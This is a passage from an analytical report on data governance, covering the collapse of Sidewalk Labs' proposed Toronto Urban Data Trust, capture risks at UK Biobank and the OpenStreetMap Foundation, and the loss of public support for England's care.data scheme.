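If the operator then kept footage for longer than the contract allowed, the trust could sue for breach of contract or publish a notice naming the garage. Sidewalk added that contracts "could potentially" let the trust enter a property and remove the sensors. That would have been a stronger power than most of the stewards in earlier sections have, because it would stop further collection without waiting for a judgment. But the trust had no statutory powers, so if the operator refused entry, it would probably have needed a court order. Removing a camera also would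 not delete footage that the operator had already copied.

Custody would have helped with the footage, as it helped UK Biobank. Sidewalk left open whether the trust would hold the data itself or only make rules requiring collectors to publish the data.

### Who wrote the rules

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, made the main objection in an expert statement for the civil liberties lawsuit. She wrote that the entity to be governed "is also positioned as the governor" (Goodman, 2020, *Affidavit of Ellen Goodman Sworn April 20 2020*). Natasha Tusikov, writing for the Centre for Free Expression (2019), thought the trust appeared to lack independence because the vendor defined the terms governing its own business.

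Dan Doctoroff, Sidewalk's chief executive, had already told Parliament that Sidewalk would be in the same position as everyone else when it applied, and that the decisions "would not be ours to make", according to the record on openparliament.ca. Sidewalk's master plan also stated that neither the company nor the agency would control the trust, and it invited discussion of rival proposals, including one to put the city's public library in charge.

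Doctoroff's answer covers who would decide each application, but not who had decided what needed one. The same gap can arise when an AI developer designs the body that will check it. Sidewalk's draft placed app and website data outside the trust's reach and did not ban the sale of personal information. Sidewalk suggested initial rules that it already used for its own pilots. It also thought the trust might gain experience by starting with Sidewalk's own proposals for Quayside, so new staff might have set their first precedents on applications from the company that wrote their procedures.

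In Sidewalk's defense, the trust could have replaced the initial rules, and the plan would have put Sidewalk under more restrictions than the law required. The agency had also asked for a vendor's help in writing the rules. When it invited bids in 2017, it sought a partner who would help create "the required governance constructs", including legal frameworks for privacy and data sharing.

Mariana Valverde, a University of Toronto scholar of local government, suspected that the whole discussion of a data trust was a distraction. In the Centre for Free Expression's *What Is a Data Trust* (2019), she compared Sidewalk's talk of one to a magic trick that kept the audience from looking at the money and the law. An expert witness in the lawsuit, whose essay is in the Platform Cooperativism Resource Library, found that the data governance proposal was among the shortest and least developed parts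 of the master plan, and thought it was in substance a procedure for licensing data collection. The garage example fits this description. Most of the detail concerns how to apply, and much less concerns how the trust would refuse a powerful applicant or survive a dispute with one.

### Whether the trust would have escaped privacy law

The law professor Lisa Austin and the computer engineer David Lie made a more technical argument in *Data Trusts and the Governance of Smart Environments* (2021). In a passage that CBA National's *Designing data trusts* quotes, they wrote that the proposal would take the trust "entirely outside of the public regulatory framework for privacy protection". Canada's federal private-sector privacy law covers commercial activities, and Ontario's laws cover public institutions. A private non-profit that regulated other people's data collection would be covered by neither.

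Sidewalk replied that existing privacy laws would still apply and the privacy commissioners would still enforce them. That is true of the garage operator, whose cameras would have remained under federal law, but Austin and Lie's point concerns the trust. If the trust only approved applications, the gap would have been fairly small, because it would have held mostly forms and contracts. If it had stored the footage, residents might have had no commissioner to complain to when the trust mishandled it. A court could perhaps have decided that charging fees made the trust's work commercial, but residents would have had to wait for that ruling. The argument is therefore strong only against a trust that stored footage, and Sidewalk had not said whether its trust would do so.

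Austin and Lie also called the model incoherent. The trust would have examined each collection of data for harms to groups as well as to individuals, but then expected the collector to publish the data by default. If a count of people in a park could harm a neighbourhood, for example by guiding where police or lenders pay attention, publishing the count would let anyone who downloaded it cause the same harm. The trust could have restricted access where the public interest required it, but the collector would have had to justify any restriction, even though the reasons for reviewing collection applied equally to release. Once the data was published, the trust, like the OpenStreetMap Foundation, would have had no way to recall the copies.

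Sidewalk made open access the default because local technology firms feared the company would monopolise the district's data. Privacy campaigners worried instead that the data would be shared too widely, and the trust was supposed to satisfy both groups.

### The trouble with "urban data"

*Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing* (Scassa, 2020) gives the fullest criticism of the category. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, sat on the agency's digital advisory panel but wrote in a personal capacity. The first problem was that urban data and transaction data overlapped. The record of a passenger's trip across the district documents a purchase and also shows how traffic moves through public streets. A household's water use appears on its bill and also describes a physical place. Sidewalk defined urban data by location and transaction data by the relationship between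 a customer and a company, so the same record could belong to both categories.

The category was also too broad. Sidewalk expected a civic group recording how people used a park, or an environmentalist measuring air quality, to apply to the trust, although anyone may lawfully do either with a notebook. The City of Toronto would also have needed permission. If the elected council had decided to put sensors on street lights across the city, a non-profit's chief data officer could have refused them in this one district. Beamish considered it inappropriate to expect a city with its own legal mandate to apply to such a body and sign its contracts.

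The trust could easily have exempted small projects and harmless measurements, as research ethics boards often do. Exempting the city would have been harder, because Sidewalk had promised a single process for all parties to show that nobody, including Sidewalk, would get special treatment.

Excluding transaction data was the more serious fault. Sidewalk argued that such data had no particular link to the district and that including them would be unworkable. It promised to apply the trust's rules to its own commercial products that used such data, but the trust could not have enforced that promise. Sean McDonald, a critic whom Scassa cites, rightly observed that under this division, the more sensitive data were, the more proprietary they would become. For example, the trust would have examined an environmentalist's air sensor but not an app that recorded where each of its users went.

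The idea behind the category was still a good one. People cannot meaningfully consent to sensors in a street, and data about groups can cause harm even when it identifies nobody. Botero Arcila argues that a trust could have covered risks that privacy law misses, and considers this kind of intermediary one of the more promising proposals in the field. Scassa would have kept the shared governance but started with actual datasets, which the organisations holding them would agree to pool for a common purpose.

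### A design made in response to complaints

Scassa's other main objection was to how Sidewalk devised the trust. The company announced the project, drew a lot of criticism and then tried to answer all of it with one institution. The trust had to protect privacy, reassure local firms, manage a public asset, keep data in Canada and make up for the lack of consent. Scassa thought this was too much for one body, and that a scheme imposed by a single interested party lacked legitimacy. She also pointed out that the community had only one of five seats, as though its members all wanted the same thing.

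Sidewalk replied that it had consulted widely. It had met all levels of government, convened a working group of independent experts and community representatives, and presented its proposal as a response to what it had heard. The consultation led Sidewalk to drop the name "civic data trust", after people asked who the trustees and beneficiaries were, and to soften its resistance to storing data in Canada. But Sidewalk chose which complaints to act on and how. If it ignored them, Torontonians could only complain again, because they had no power to replace its board as the cooperatives' members can.

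Involving the right people earlier would not have been simple, because Quayside was largely empty and its future residents were unknown. Elected councillors could have spoken for them, which is one reason Beamish wanted the city to have a clearer role. The city's planners had offered only preliminary comments, and the city's full review was to follow the agency's decision. Botero Arcila argues that this arrangement let the mayor support the project without taking responsibility for it.

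### Whether the agency could approve it

Relying largely on Beamish's letter, Botero Arcila argues that the trust was also incompatible with Canadian data protection law. A company generally needs a person's consent to collect their personal information for commercial purposes. A city instead needs a legal basis, such as a statute that expressly authorises the collection. A trust's approval is neither consent nor a legal basis. Sidewalk planned to put up signs about the sensors, but anyone who objected could only avoid the street. Beamish also warned that a company might take the trust's approval as proof that its project was legal, and his office might later find that it was not.

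The conflict was narrower than the word "incompatible" suggests. Sidewalk wanted the trust's rules to apply on top of the law, and a private contract can demand more than the law does. The trust's rules for data that never concerned identifiable people did not contradict any law. The difficulty came from using sensors to collect personal data in public places. When Sidewalk abandoned the trust in October 2019 and promised to follow existing law, it still had not explained how it would obtain consent from people in the street.

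The civil liberties association's lawsuit challenged Waterfront Toronto's authority to make policy on personal data. The provincial act that governs the agency gives it the powers of a natural person to carry out its purposes, which concern redeveloping the waterfront, creating jobs and providing parks and housing. The association argued that making data policy was not among those purposes and that, even if the agency had that power, it had no right to hand it to Sidewalk. The agency answered that the harms were speculative and that every plan would still need the city's approval and have to comply with federal and provincial rules.

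No court ruled on this, because the association dropped the case once Sidewalk had left. Botero Arcila thinks it a stretch to read powers over data policy into a mandate from the early 2000s, but accepts that the lawsuit came before there was a final plan to judge. The agency's authority depends largely on what kind of rule the trust would have made. Any landowner can refuse to let a tenant install cameras, and an agency with the powers of a natural person could presumably put the same condition in a lease. It could also have a non-profit check the cameras. But a contract with Sidewalk could not oblige the city or neighbouring landowners to obey that non-profit. Sidewalk wanted the trust's rules to bind anyone who needed a permit to build or operate in the district, which would have required the cooperation of the public authorities that issue permits.

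Sidewalk knew that a statute would give the trust a firmer basis. It suggested that the trust might later become a public agency, but did not want to wait for legislation to set it up. Scassa saw this hurry as one cause of the failure, because the trust would have had the least authority early on, when it was writing its rules and approving its first sensors.

### Why the project ended

Doctoroff blamed the withdrawal on "unprecedented economic uncertainty" in the world and in Toronto's property market. The timing supports him, since Sidewalk withdrew in the first months of the pandemic, when nobody knew what the offices and flats it planned to build would be worth. But companies have good reasons to prefer this kind of explanation, and CBA National reported that even the project's supporters thought the real reason was its plans for personal data.

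The dispute over land may help explain why the economic shock ended the project. The agency first offered 12 acres, but in its original bid Sidewalk envisioned developing all 800 acres of the eastern waterfront. Its 2019 plan covered 190 acres, and Sidewalk justified the larger area by saying that some of its ideas needed scale. Some opponents called the plan a land grab. The October 2019 agreement cut the project back to the original 12 acres. If Sidewalk was right about scale, the project was already much less attractive when the pandemic began.

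Distrust of Google began in the first weeks and motivated much of the opposition, but it does not seem to have been the majority view. In a poll in the first half of 2019, about 55% of Torontonians supported the project and 17% opposed it, and business leaders published an open letter in its favour that July. A determined minority could still make the project slower and more expensive through a lawsuit, constant scrutiny and pressure on the agency.

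The trust clearly ended because of objections to it. The agency's advisers, the privacy commissioner and many academics had criticised it, and the agency made dropping it a condition of continuing the project. But this happened six months before Sidewalk left, so the trust cannot have been the immediate cause of the withdrawal. Botero Arcila argues that the project "perhaps had to fail" because no adequate legal framework existed for it. This may be why the project could not win people's confidence, but no court or regulator had stopped it.

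Most likely, the fight over data delayed Sidewalk and weakened its bargaining position, the agency used that weakness to shrink the site, and the pandemic then ended a project with little left to gain. Only Sidewalk's internal forecasts could show how much each of these factors mattered.

### Evidence from a body that never opened

Nobody can know whether the trust's chief data officer would have turned down Sidewalk while Sidewalk's fees helped pay the officer's salary, whether a garage would have let the trust's staff remove its cameras, or whether the published data would have stayed anonymous. The critics could be wrong about any of these. Several of the harshest critics were also expert witnesses for the side that was suing, although the text of the master plan supports most of what they said about its design.

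The evidence on Waterfront Toronto is much better. In one round of negotiation and without a court order, the agency made Sidewalk give up the trust, the category of urban data and 178 acres. Sidewalk needed the agency's agreement to build anything, and the agency had set a date after which either side could withdraw. NHS England had similar leverage when it kept family doctors' records off UK Biobank's platform until there was an output check. If Waterfront Toronto had signed the final agreement first and left the digital rules to the trust, it would have had to rely on whatever that agreement said.

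## Capture: who appoints, funds and informs the steward

The Urban Data Trust never opened, so nobody can know whether Sidewalk Labs would have captured it. UK Biobank and OpenStreetMap have each run for about two decades, long enough for companies, funders and researchers to gain influence over them. Capture is hard for outsiders to prove because a steward that serves those it should be checking still holds meetings, publishes minutes and occasionally refuses a request.

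### What capture is not

A steward can depend on a funder without being captured, though people sometimes confuse the two. Suppose the imaginary town's charity gets most of its money from a national diabetes foundation. The foundation could press the access committee to rush approvals for its own scientists, or it could withhold money until the charity improved its security. The charity depends on the foundation in both cases, but it is captured only if it rushes the approvals, because then it serves someone it should be checking.

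A steward's purpose can also change without anyone capturing the steward. Residents who thought they were helping research into heart disease might learn ten years later that the committee now approves studies of income or insurance risk. They may have good reason to feel cheated, even if no company asked for the change and the committee just read its rules a little more broadly each year.

A steward's staff can work closely with users without being captured, though this too can look suspicious. Helping the drug company fill in its application, or fixing software after its scientists complain, is part of their job, and a steward that never listened to researchers would write bad rules. Dropping a safeguard for that company while keeping it for everyone else would be capture.

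### Three routes and a test for each

The organisations a steward checks can influence it through appointments, money or information. It is exposed through appointments if they can choose, outvote or dismiss the people who make its decisions. It is exposed through money if refusing one of them would cost it income that it could not replace. It is exposed through information if it would not find out about a breach unless the organisation responsible reported it.

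Failing a test shows only that capture could happen. To show that it has happened, a critic needs to find a decision that favoured the organisation and can't be explained by the steward's purpose or by how it treated similar applicants.

The Swiss health cooperative MIDATA is well informed about how data are used while they stay on its platform, because it logs every access. Its funding leaves it more open to capture, since some of its income comes from projects its board approves. Its members elect the board, but if only 30 of them attended an assembly, a hospital could outvote them by paying for 31 of its staff to join at 40 francs each, unless somebody noticed. The Toronto trust would have failed the funding test from its first day, because applicants' fees would have paid the salary of the officer who judged their applications.

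### UK Biobank's board and its ethics council

UK Biobank is a company as well as a charity. Its *Our Board* describes the trustees as accountable to the company's members, two research funders called the Medical Research Council and Wellcome. Both have representatives on the board, as do two medical charities (the British Heart Foundation and Cancer Research UK) and the publicly funded National Institute for Health and Care Research, but the volunteers do not elect anyone to it.

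These funders do not sign the access agreement, but they pay for a lot of health research and want scientists to use the data widely. UK Biobank describes its open access model as "at the core of our founding funders' vision". In 2019, senior people from the Medical Research Council and Wellcome attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to use the resource. By 2025, one in five successful applications came from China, and intelligence officials were worried, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. The funders clearly had influence, but this is weak evidence of capture, because UK Biobank exists to support research and its volunteers agreed to use by scientists around the world. The risk is that a board full of research funders will notice the harm from a delayed study sooner than the harm from a leak.

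For its first decade or so, UK Biobank also had an outside monitor, the Ethics and Governance Council, which the Medical Research Council and Wellcome set up around the time recruitment began. The council monitored whether UK Biobank was keeping its promises to volunteers and reported its findings publicly, but it could not block a project. In a letter to a medical journal, *Role of the UK Biobank Ethics and Governance Council*, its representatives insisted that it was "not a creation of UK Biobank" and did not decide who could use the data.

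In 2018 an Ethics Advisory Committee replaced the council. According to UK Biobank's *Ethics*, the council recommended the change because UK Biobank had grown quickly and closer integration would make the oversight more effective. This argument has some merit, since an outside council may hear about a decision only after the board has made it, whereas a committee that includes board members can comment earlier.

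The committee is less independent as a result. Under its original terms of reference (UK Biobank, 2018), its role was to advise the board. The terms published by UK Biobank (2025) allow up to three trustees, four outsiders and two volunteers, none of whom may be involved in day-to-day management. Outsiders and volunteers can outnumber the trustees, but the board appoints every member and the chair must be a trustee. The current chair, Nicola Perrin, led the policy team at Wellcome for fourteen years, according to UK Biobank.

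The committee's remit also lacks the council's most useful task, reporting publicly on whether UK Biobank was keeping its promises. The council's agreement makes a hostile takeover unlikely, but since 2018 no body outside UK Biobank has had that reporting duty.

One remaining check is a research ethics committee that UK Biobank does not appoint. Its volunteer members, some of them experts and some members of the public, decide every five years whether to renew approval for the whole resource. The last approval was due for review in April 2026, the month of the data sale, but the Health Research Authority had extended it by six months at UK Biobank's request. Between reviews, the committee still depends heavily on what UK Biobank tells it.

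### Access for insurance companies

When UK Biobank was announced in 2002, some people feared that insurers would use its data to refuse cover to people with particular genes. UK Biobank promised that this would not happen. Until February 2006 it stated on its website that insurance companies would not get individual results, "nor will they be allowed access to anonymised data".

In *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* (The Observer, November 2023), Das reported that UK Biobank had given insurance consultancies and technology firms access to its data several times between 2020 and 2023. One of them, ReMark International, wanted hospital records and smartwatch data for an algorithm to predict disease and death. Another, the Canadian firm Lydia.ai, sells personal health scores. Das found no evidence that insurers had used the data to decide on anyone's policy.

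UK Biobank replied that the old promise no longer applied because it dated from before recruitment. Volunteers had received new leaflets and consent forms, which allowed private firms to use the data for health research. Rory Collins, the chief executive, called the article "extremely misleading", according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge* (2023). But the new forms did not mention insurers, as Das pointed out, and did not correct the earlier promise, so a volunteer who remembered it from the news had no reason to think it had lapsed.

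UK Biobank's handling of the insurance firms looks much more like a change of purpose than capture. Insurers did not appoint trustees, and researchers paid only £3,000 to £9,000 for access, a trivial sum for a charity of UK Biobank's size. UK Biobank also seems to have treated the insurance firms like any other applicant. Its error was to apply its general rule to them after promising an exception.

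In *Asserting the public interest in health data*, Metcalf and Sadowski object to the general rule itself. They argue that insurers study populations to find new categories of risk, then sort their customers by those categories. This can harm people who never joined UK Biobank, and removing names from the records does nothing to prevent it. They also found an old statement in which UK Biobank called it "virtually impossible" that it would approve an application from the tobacco industry. UK Biobank had thus already accepted that an applicant's motives can matter, even if the project concerns health. This is a good reason to think the insurers' projects fell outside the public interest, though Metcalf and Sadowski predicted harm from such tools but did not measure it.

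Their 2024 article also says that UK Biobank has an independent Ethics and Governance Council, though the council had ceased to exist six years earlier. The mistake is understandable, but it gave UK Biobank credit for an outside check it no longer had. A newspaper compared the insurers' access with UK Biobank's promises. The council might not have objected to that access, but it would have had a duty to make the comparison itself and publish its view.

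According to the *Participant newsletter 2024/25*, UK Biobank's Access Committee decided in January 2025 to stop approving insurance companies, after hearing from the Ethics Advisory Committee and a panel of volunteers. The internal bodies could therefore change a policy, but they did so 14 months after the story broke and about five years after access began. Withdrawals can't have forced the decision, because the coverage led to only 31 confirmed ones.

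### Drug companies that pay

The money test matters more for drug companies. Fourteen of them are funding a study of proteins in the volunteers' blood, with matching money from the government, according to UK Biobank's *Report and Financial Statements* (2025). The Sergey Brin Family Foundation, set up by a co-founder of Google, pays for a dementia study, and UK Biobank's cloud storage provider donates some of the storage. UK Biobank could probably survive losing any one of these sponsors, but an individual project might not survive losing its sponsor.

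In return, four companies that helped pay for UK Biobank's genome sequencing began using its analysis platform in late 2020, while other researchers had to wait until September 2021. Giving companies early access to data they paid to create is an ordinary commercial arrangement, and UK Biobank was open about it.

More recently, UK Biobank has been developing a scheme that would let outside organisations hold its data in their own secure environments. Members of the drug companies' protein consortium were the first to try it. Organisations must show that their controls are equivalent to those on UK Biobank's own platform, which was a low standard in 2025 because that platform had no output check. The companies may well have had better security than UK Biobank did, and the scheme may open to others later. But if sponsors kept this access on terms that a university with equally good security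 could not get, that would be evidence of capture.

### The 2026 review

After the April 2026 data sale, UK Biobank's board asked an Oversight Committee to investigate. All five members already served on UK Biobank committees. Bernard Taylor, who led the review, chaired the Audit and Risk Committee and the Information Governance Committee. Michael Ferguson chaired the Access Committee and Perrin the Ethics Advisory Committee. Anthony Finkelstein, a former national security adviser, and Adrian Smith, a former president of the Royal Society, were outside members of the Information Governance Committee.

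Jonathan Sellors, UK Biobank's general counsel, was the review's secretary. He had told Collins about the incident, joined the calls with government officials and spoken to the data protection regulator. Taylor and Ferguson interviewed him, six other executives and two volunteers in a single day. Nothing suggests that Sellors changed a finding. But an employee who wanted to complain about the executives would have had to approach a committee whose secretary was one of them, and the committee interviewed no staff below executive level.

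The members had an interest in some of the findings. Taylor was investigating a failure of controls that his own committee, UK Biobank's Audit and Risk Committee, had been responsible for reviewing. Three of the five reviewers sat on the Information Governance Committee, which had set up the crisis procedures. The Oversight Committee concluded that these procedures had "worked well", except that they were too slow to alert the board. The reviewers listed, year by year, the delays in building an output check, but they did not examine whether the board should have closed the platform until it had one.

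Their sharpest criticism was that the executives were slow to inform others. The full board heard about the sale only on 21 April, a week after the anonymous email and a day after UK Biobank had briefed a minister. Trustees cannot supervise managers who tell them about a crisis a week late. The finding was fair, but it was also the one that cast the trustees as victims.

The committee brought in an outside risk expert, who attended the interviews and wrote a separate section of the report. That section contains some of the most damaging observations, covering the failure to detect the sale, overstretched teams, slow information flows and dated infrastructure. UK Biobank published all of these criticisms, which a captured review would probably have avoided. But the committee chose the expert and did not name them, so outsiders cannot check whether the expert had worked for UK Biobank before.

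medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* attacks the review as neither comprehensive nor forensic. The campaigners object to the in-house secretary, the single day of interviews and the narrow scope. UK Biobank's chief executive had told the BBC about Yale University's breach as an example of its willingness to act, but the review did not cover Yale. medConfidential also believes that volunteers' data had appeared online more than 500 times, and it accuses the board of excluding those leaks from the terms of reference. That overstates the case a little. The terms confined the committee to the April incident and its direct and indirect causes, and the committee did discuss the records that researchers had posted on GitHub. But it gave no count of those leaks, and readers could easily have missed how common they were.

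For comparison, medConfidential points to the 2014 Partridge Review of an NHS body's past releases of patient data. Nick Partridge was a director of the organisation that had taken over the body's work, but he had outside accountants check the releases. An insider can evidently run a thorough review if the scope is wide and someone else checks the records. UK Biobank's committee had the power to hire such help but used outside expertise mainly for commentary.

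The review impressed many scientists. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, the geneticist Ewan Birney called it "independent, thorough". Birney is a paid consultant to a company that has sequenced genomes for UK Biobank. John Danesh, who approved of the recommendations, sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee. The cancer researcher Charles Swanton, who found the investigation comprehensive, disclosed a direct interest in the platform reopening. These connections do not make their opinions wrong, but with 22,000 researchers using the data, it is hard to find an expert on large health datasets who doesn't need UK Biobank's goodwill. Andrew Morris, director of Health Data Research UK, also praised the review but added that restoring confidence would take independent scrutiny.

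BioNews (2026), a genetics news service, also called the committee independent, but UK Biobank did not. Collins had promised volunteers a "Board-led" investigation, and UK Biobank states on its website that three of the reviewers were trustees.

The nine recommendations are the best evidence against a whitewash, because they require UK Biobank to do costly security and deletion work. They also require staff to tell a board committee about any serious incident within 24 hours. Some researchers found them too strict. Louise Thomas, who develops ways to analyse medical images, called them "perhaps unnecessarily strong" and warned that her kind of work would stop without an exemption.

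The reviewers were therefore willing to impose burdens on UK Biobank's management and users. They were less well placed to judge the trustees. They later supervised the implementation of their own recommendations and assessed the executives' culture and skills.

### A hundred new members at OpenStreetMap

The members of the OpenStreetMap Foundation elect its board, and almost anyone can join for a small fee. On 15 November 2018, a month before an election, 100 new accounts appeared at the foundation, which then had about 1,040 members. Most of the accounts' email addresses were linked to a single internet address belonging to GlobalLogic, a company that edits maps for other companies and had already drawn complaints about the quality of its work.

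According to weeklyOSM (2018), 681 members voted that year. If 100 newcomers had also voted, they would have cast about one vote in eight. The election filled two seats by ranked ballot, so a candidate needed just over a third of the vote to be sure of winning. GlobalLogic's staff could not have elected anyone by themselves, but they could have decided a close contest.

The foundation's protection turned out to be weak. OpenStreetMap Foundation's *100 new OSMF membership accounts on 2018.11.15* reports that the board had seven days to reject new members without giving a reason. The directors considered provisionally rejecting the accounts while volunteers investigated. The proposal's title, recorded in OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Board/Minutes/2018-12-20* (2018), covered all applications from India on 15 November, so it might have caught honest mappers too. The directors voted the proposal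 down, and the accounts became memberships.

The accounts could not vote in the election because they were registered a few hours too late. Voters had to have been members for 30 days before the annual meeting on 15 December, and the foundation counted from the start of the day, which excluded people who joined during 15 November. The foundation later acknowledged that its rules could legally be read another way. GlobalLogic asked the board to clarify whether its staff could vote and denied that any of the accounts were fake.

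Guillaume Rischard, a volunteer on the working group that handles memberships, told all the board candidates what had happened. He was a candidate himself and so had something to gain from raising the alarm. Five of the seven candidates then signed an email asking the board for a full investigation and promising rules to prevent electoral fraud.

 

After investigating for more than a month, the working group concluded that the staff had not signed up individually and that the company's accounts contradicted each other. It strongly suspected an attempt to influence the election, though it could not establish a motive. The board asked for more time and wanted to publish the report alongside its own statement, but the volunteers published on their own schedule, on 26 January 2019. GlobalLogic then offered to withdraw the memberships, and the board accepted in February.

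Members, candidates and volunteers did more than the directors to close this route. Rischard won one of four seats at the next election, according to OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Annual General Meetings/2019/Election to Board* (2019). Since 2020 the foundation has also offered free membership to people who have mapped on at least 42 days in the past year. This weakens a bloc of paid-for accounts by adding real mappers to the electorate, but employees who map all day for a company can easily qualify too.

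### Paid mappers and Overture

Companies including Apple, Microsoft and Facebook also influence OpenStreetMap by hiring teams of mappers to edit it. Jennings Anderson, Dipto Sarkar and Leysia Palen studied these teams in 2019 and found that they had a major effect on the road network, while unpaid mappers edited more of the buildings and shops and still made most edits on average.

Edits do not carry votes, so even a large share of them would not give a company control of the OpenStreetMap Foundation. Paid teams can still crowd out local mappers or fill the map with whatever suits a delivery business. To address this, the foundation adopted guidelines for organised editing, which ask companies to disclose who is editing for them. The board approved the guidelines on 15 November 2018, the same day as the mass sign-up, so they were not a response to it. The volunteers who drafted them had consulted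 humanitarian groups, ordinary mappers and the advisory board, where corporate members have seats. This was ordinary cooperation with users, since the companies could comment but not decide.

Corporate members also pay the foundation fees, so the money test applies. The ride-hailing company Grab is a corporate member, and the foundation's licensing volunteers have been slow to pursue a complaint about missing credit in its app. But they have been just as slow with complaints about the parcel company Evri and the bottle maker Dopper. A shortage of volunteers and lawyers explains the delay better than Grab's fee does.

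In December 2022 Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and the navigation company TomTom launched the Overture Maps Foundation, a separate body hosted by the Linux Foundation. Overture combines OpenStreetMap's data with data from companies and governments and publishes the result in a standard format. It has no community of volunteer editors, and the companies that pay for the highest membership level steer it. Overture presents itself as a complement to OpenStreetMap and encourages its members to keep contributing there.

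The launch is better described as an exit than as a corporate takeover, which is how some mappers saw it. The companies did not change OpenStreetMap's board, licence or rules, and they would have had little need to build another foundation if they had controlled OpenStreetMap's. They wanted consistent data and a say in decisions, and a foundation run by volunteers could not promise either.

OpenStreetMap's licence lets anyone copy the whole map, so the companies could easily leave the foundation's governance, but the licence still applied to the data they took. Overture has to publish the layers that draw on OpenStreetMap under the same share-alike licence. It can choose more permissive terms only for layers built from other sources, such as its list of shops and businesses.

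An exit can still lead to capture later. If the companies moved their fees and mapping teams to Overture, the foundation might be tempted to weaken share-alike to win them back. Members and active contributors would both have to approve such a change, so volunteers have a veto that the board could not easily override. The more likely danger is a slow loss of money and paid editors, which would leave the foundation independent but weaker.

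### When outside pressure helps

Some of the best decisions in these cases came from organisations that had power over the steward. Wellcome helped to pay for UK Biobank's automated output check, NHS England made the check a condition of sharing family doctors' records, and ministers insisted on closing the platform after the sale. UK Biobank looks badly exposed to all three when judged by who appoints and funds it, but they used their power to protect the volunteers, whose interests UK Biobank was already supposed to serve.

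Researchers have pushed in the other direction and won exemptions that let about 200 institutions keep downloading data. The imaging scientists who first objected to the platform had a real problem, and UK Biobank did not exempt everyone who found it inconvenient. The exemptions would look more like capture if they continued after the platform could handle the researchers' work. Most expire at the end of 2026, so UK Biobank will soon have to decide whether to renew them.

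Funders also get only the improvements they ask for. Wellcome's earlier £20 million paid for the platform itself, which opened without an output check.

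## Legitimacy: consent, public support and the right to leave

Even if a steward keeps firm control of its data and avoids capture, the people in its records may still ask what gives it the right to decide for them. Stewards usually have one of three answers: each person consented, an elected government authorized the steward, or the people affected have a say in the decisions.

UK Biobank relies on consent, and its participants all volunteered and signed a form. But they agreed to health research in general, many years ago, and could not have foreseen most of the projects that now use their records. Fiona Caldicott, then the official adviser on patient confidentiality in England, likewise found it hard to argue that ordinary patients had consented to uses they could not anticipate, under procedures they could not understand (National Data Guardian, *Review of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs*,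 2016).

An elected government can authorise a steward to use everyone's records, including those of people who would never answer a letter asking for consent. This matters to researchers, because people who volunteer for studies often differ from people who don't. But hardly anyone chooses a party for its policy on medical records, so winning an election is poor evidence that voters want a particular scheme.

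Members of a health data cooperative have a say because they can vote out its board. Smaller groups can act through organisations they already have. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes work with three advocacy organisations for people with dwarfism or impaired vision. Each was publishing 400 photographs of its community so that AI image generators would depict such people better. After interviews and a webinar on copyright, the organisations adapted the clauses of a standard Creative Commons licence. They could, for example, bar particular industries from using the photographs or require respectful portrayal. The exercise made their choices easier to understand, but the organisations still worried about who would monitor the users. Members had only an indirect say, since one project leader in each organisation made the final decisions.

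### Lawful but not accepted

Suppose a statute lets the imaginary town's council use medical records to plan local services. The council sends every household a leaflet about shorter waiting times. It then tells a property company how many people in each part of town have dementia, so the company can decide where to build a private care home. The council's lawyers have approved the contract, and nobody could identify a resident from the figures.

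Residents who read about the deal in the newspaper may still be furious, because the leaflet led them to expect something else and they had no chance to object. Some may then tell their doctor less, which would harm their care and make the records less useful. Their complaint is reasonable, though a court would probably reject it.

Researchers sometimes say that a body in the council's position lacks a social licence. *The social licence for data-intensive health research* traces the idea to the sociologist Everett Hughes, who wrote in the 1950s about the approval communities give certain professions. The idea later became common in discussions of mining, where a company can obey every environmental rule and still face protests and delays if people living nearby think it behaves badly.

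### care.data

England's care.data scheme is the best-known case of a health data project that had legal authority but no social licence. NHS England, which runs the health service, planned to extract patients' records from family doctors every month and combine them with hospital data. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 had set up a public body with the power to collect the records, and family doctors' contracts required them to hand the records over unless a patient objected. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) lists the scheme's six official aims, ranging from better treatment to economic growth.

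Ministers had promised in 2013 that patients could stop confidential information from leaving their doctor's surgery, or stop the central body from passing on anything that identified them, whether it came from a surgery or a hospital. NHS England had to make sure people knew this. In January 2014 it sent leaflets to 26.5 million households, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*.

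The leaflets went to households rather than to named patients, so they were easy to mistake for junk mail. They explained the benefits of sharing records but not the risks, although the central body had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases. They did not include an opt-out form or name the scheme, so readers had to visit a website to find out what it was called.

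The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the British Medical Association (BMA) and the patient watchdog Healthwatch England all criticised care.data. NHS England paused the scheme on 18 February 2014, with extraction due to start that spring. NHS England (2014) conceded that patients needed more time to learn about the scheme and their right to object. The pause was supposed to last six months, but NHS England closed the scheme in July 2016. It did so because Caldicott had proposed a consent and opt-out model that went further than the one planned for care.data, according to the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*.

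Carter and her co-authors do not think a more detailed leaflet would have been enough. They point to studies in which people who joined medical research paid little attention to the small print and relied on signs that the researchers were trustworthy, such as a familiar institution and a consent form. NHS England offered few such signs. The scheme also changed what people expected of their family doctor, who would now pass on what patients had said in confidence. Because the scheme was meant partly to drive economic growth, people could not be sure it was for the public good.

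Officials had some reason to expect public support. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences had argued that the public would accept much freer use of medical records than the regulators allowed. But Carter and colleagues note that most of the evidence on patients' support came from people who had agreed to join a particular study, often because they already had an interest in the disease.

The mass opt-out of 2021, when the government tried again to collect family doctors' records, is evidence against blaming poor communication, which would be easy to fix. The 2021 plan had its own faults, but people also distrusted it because of care.data. *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*, from the health policy think tank PHG Foundation, argues that such controversies have a cumulative effect, each making people more ready to believe that officials launch health data projects before testing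 the safeguards.

### What people say they will accept

Caldicott's team ran eight focus groups across England, surveyed more than 400 patients and care users online, and compared the results with earlier research. People expected the staff treating them to share information and were annoyed when they had to repeat themselves. They disagreed about other uses. Some cared most about privacy and suspected that companies would use their records for marketing or insurance, while others cared more about finding new treatments. People broadly supported using records to run the health service if someone explained the benefits clearly, but they wanted the data anonymised wherever possible. Many did not understand what choices they already had.

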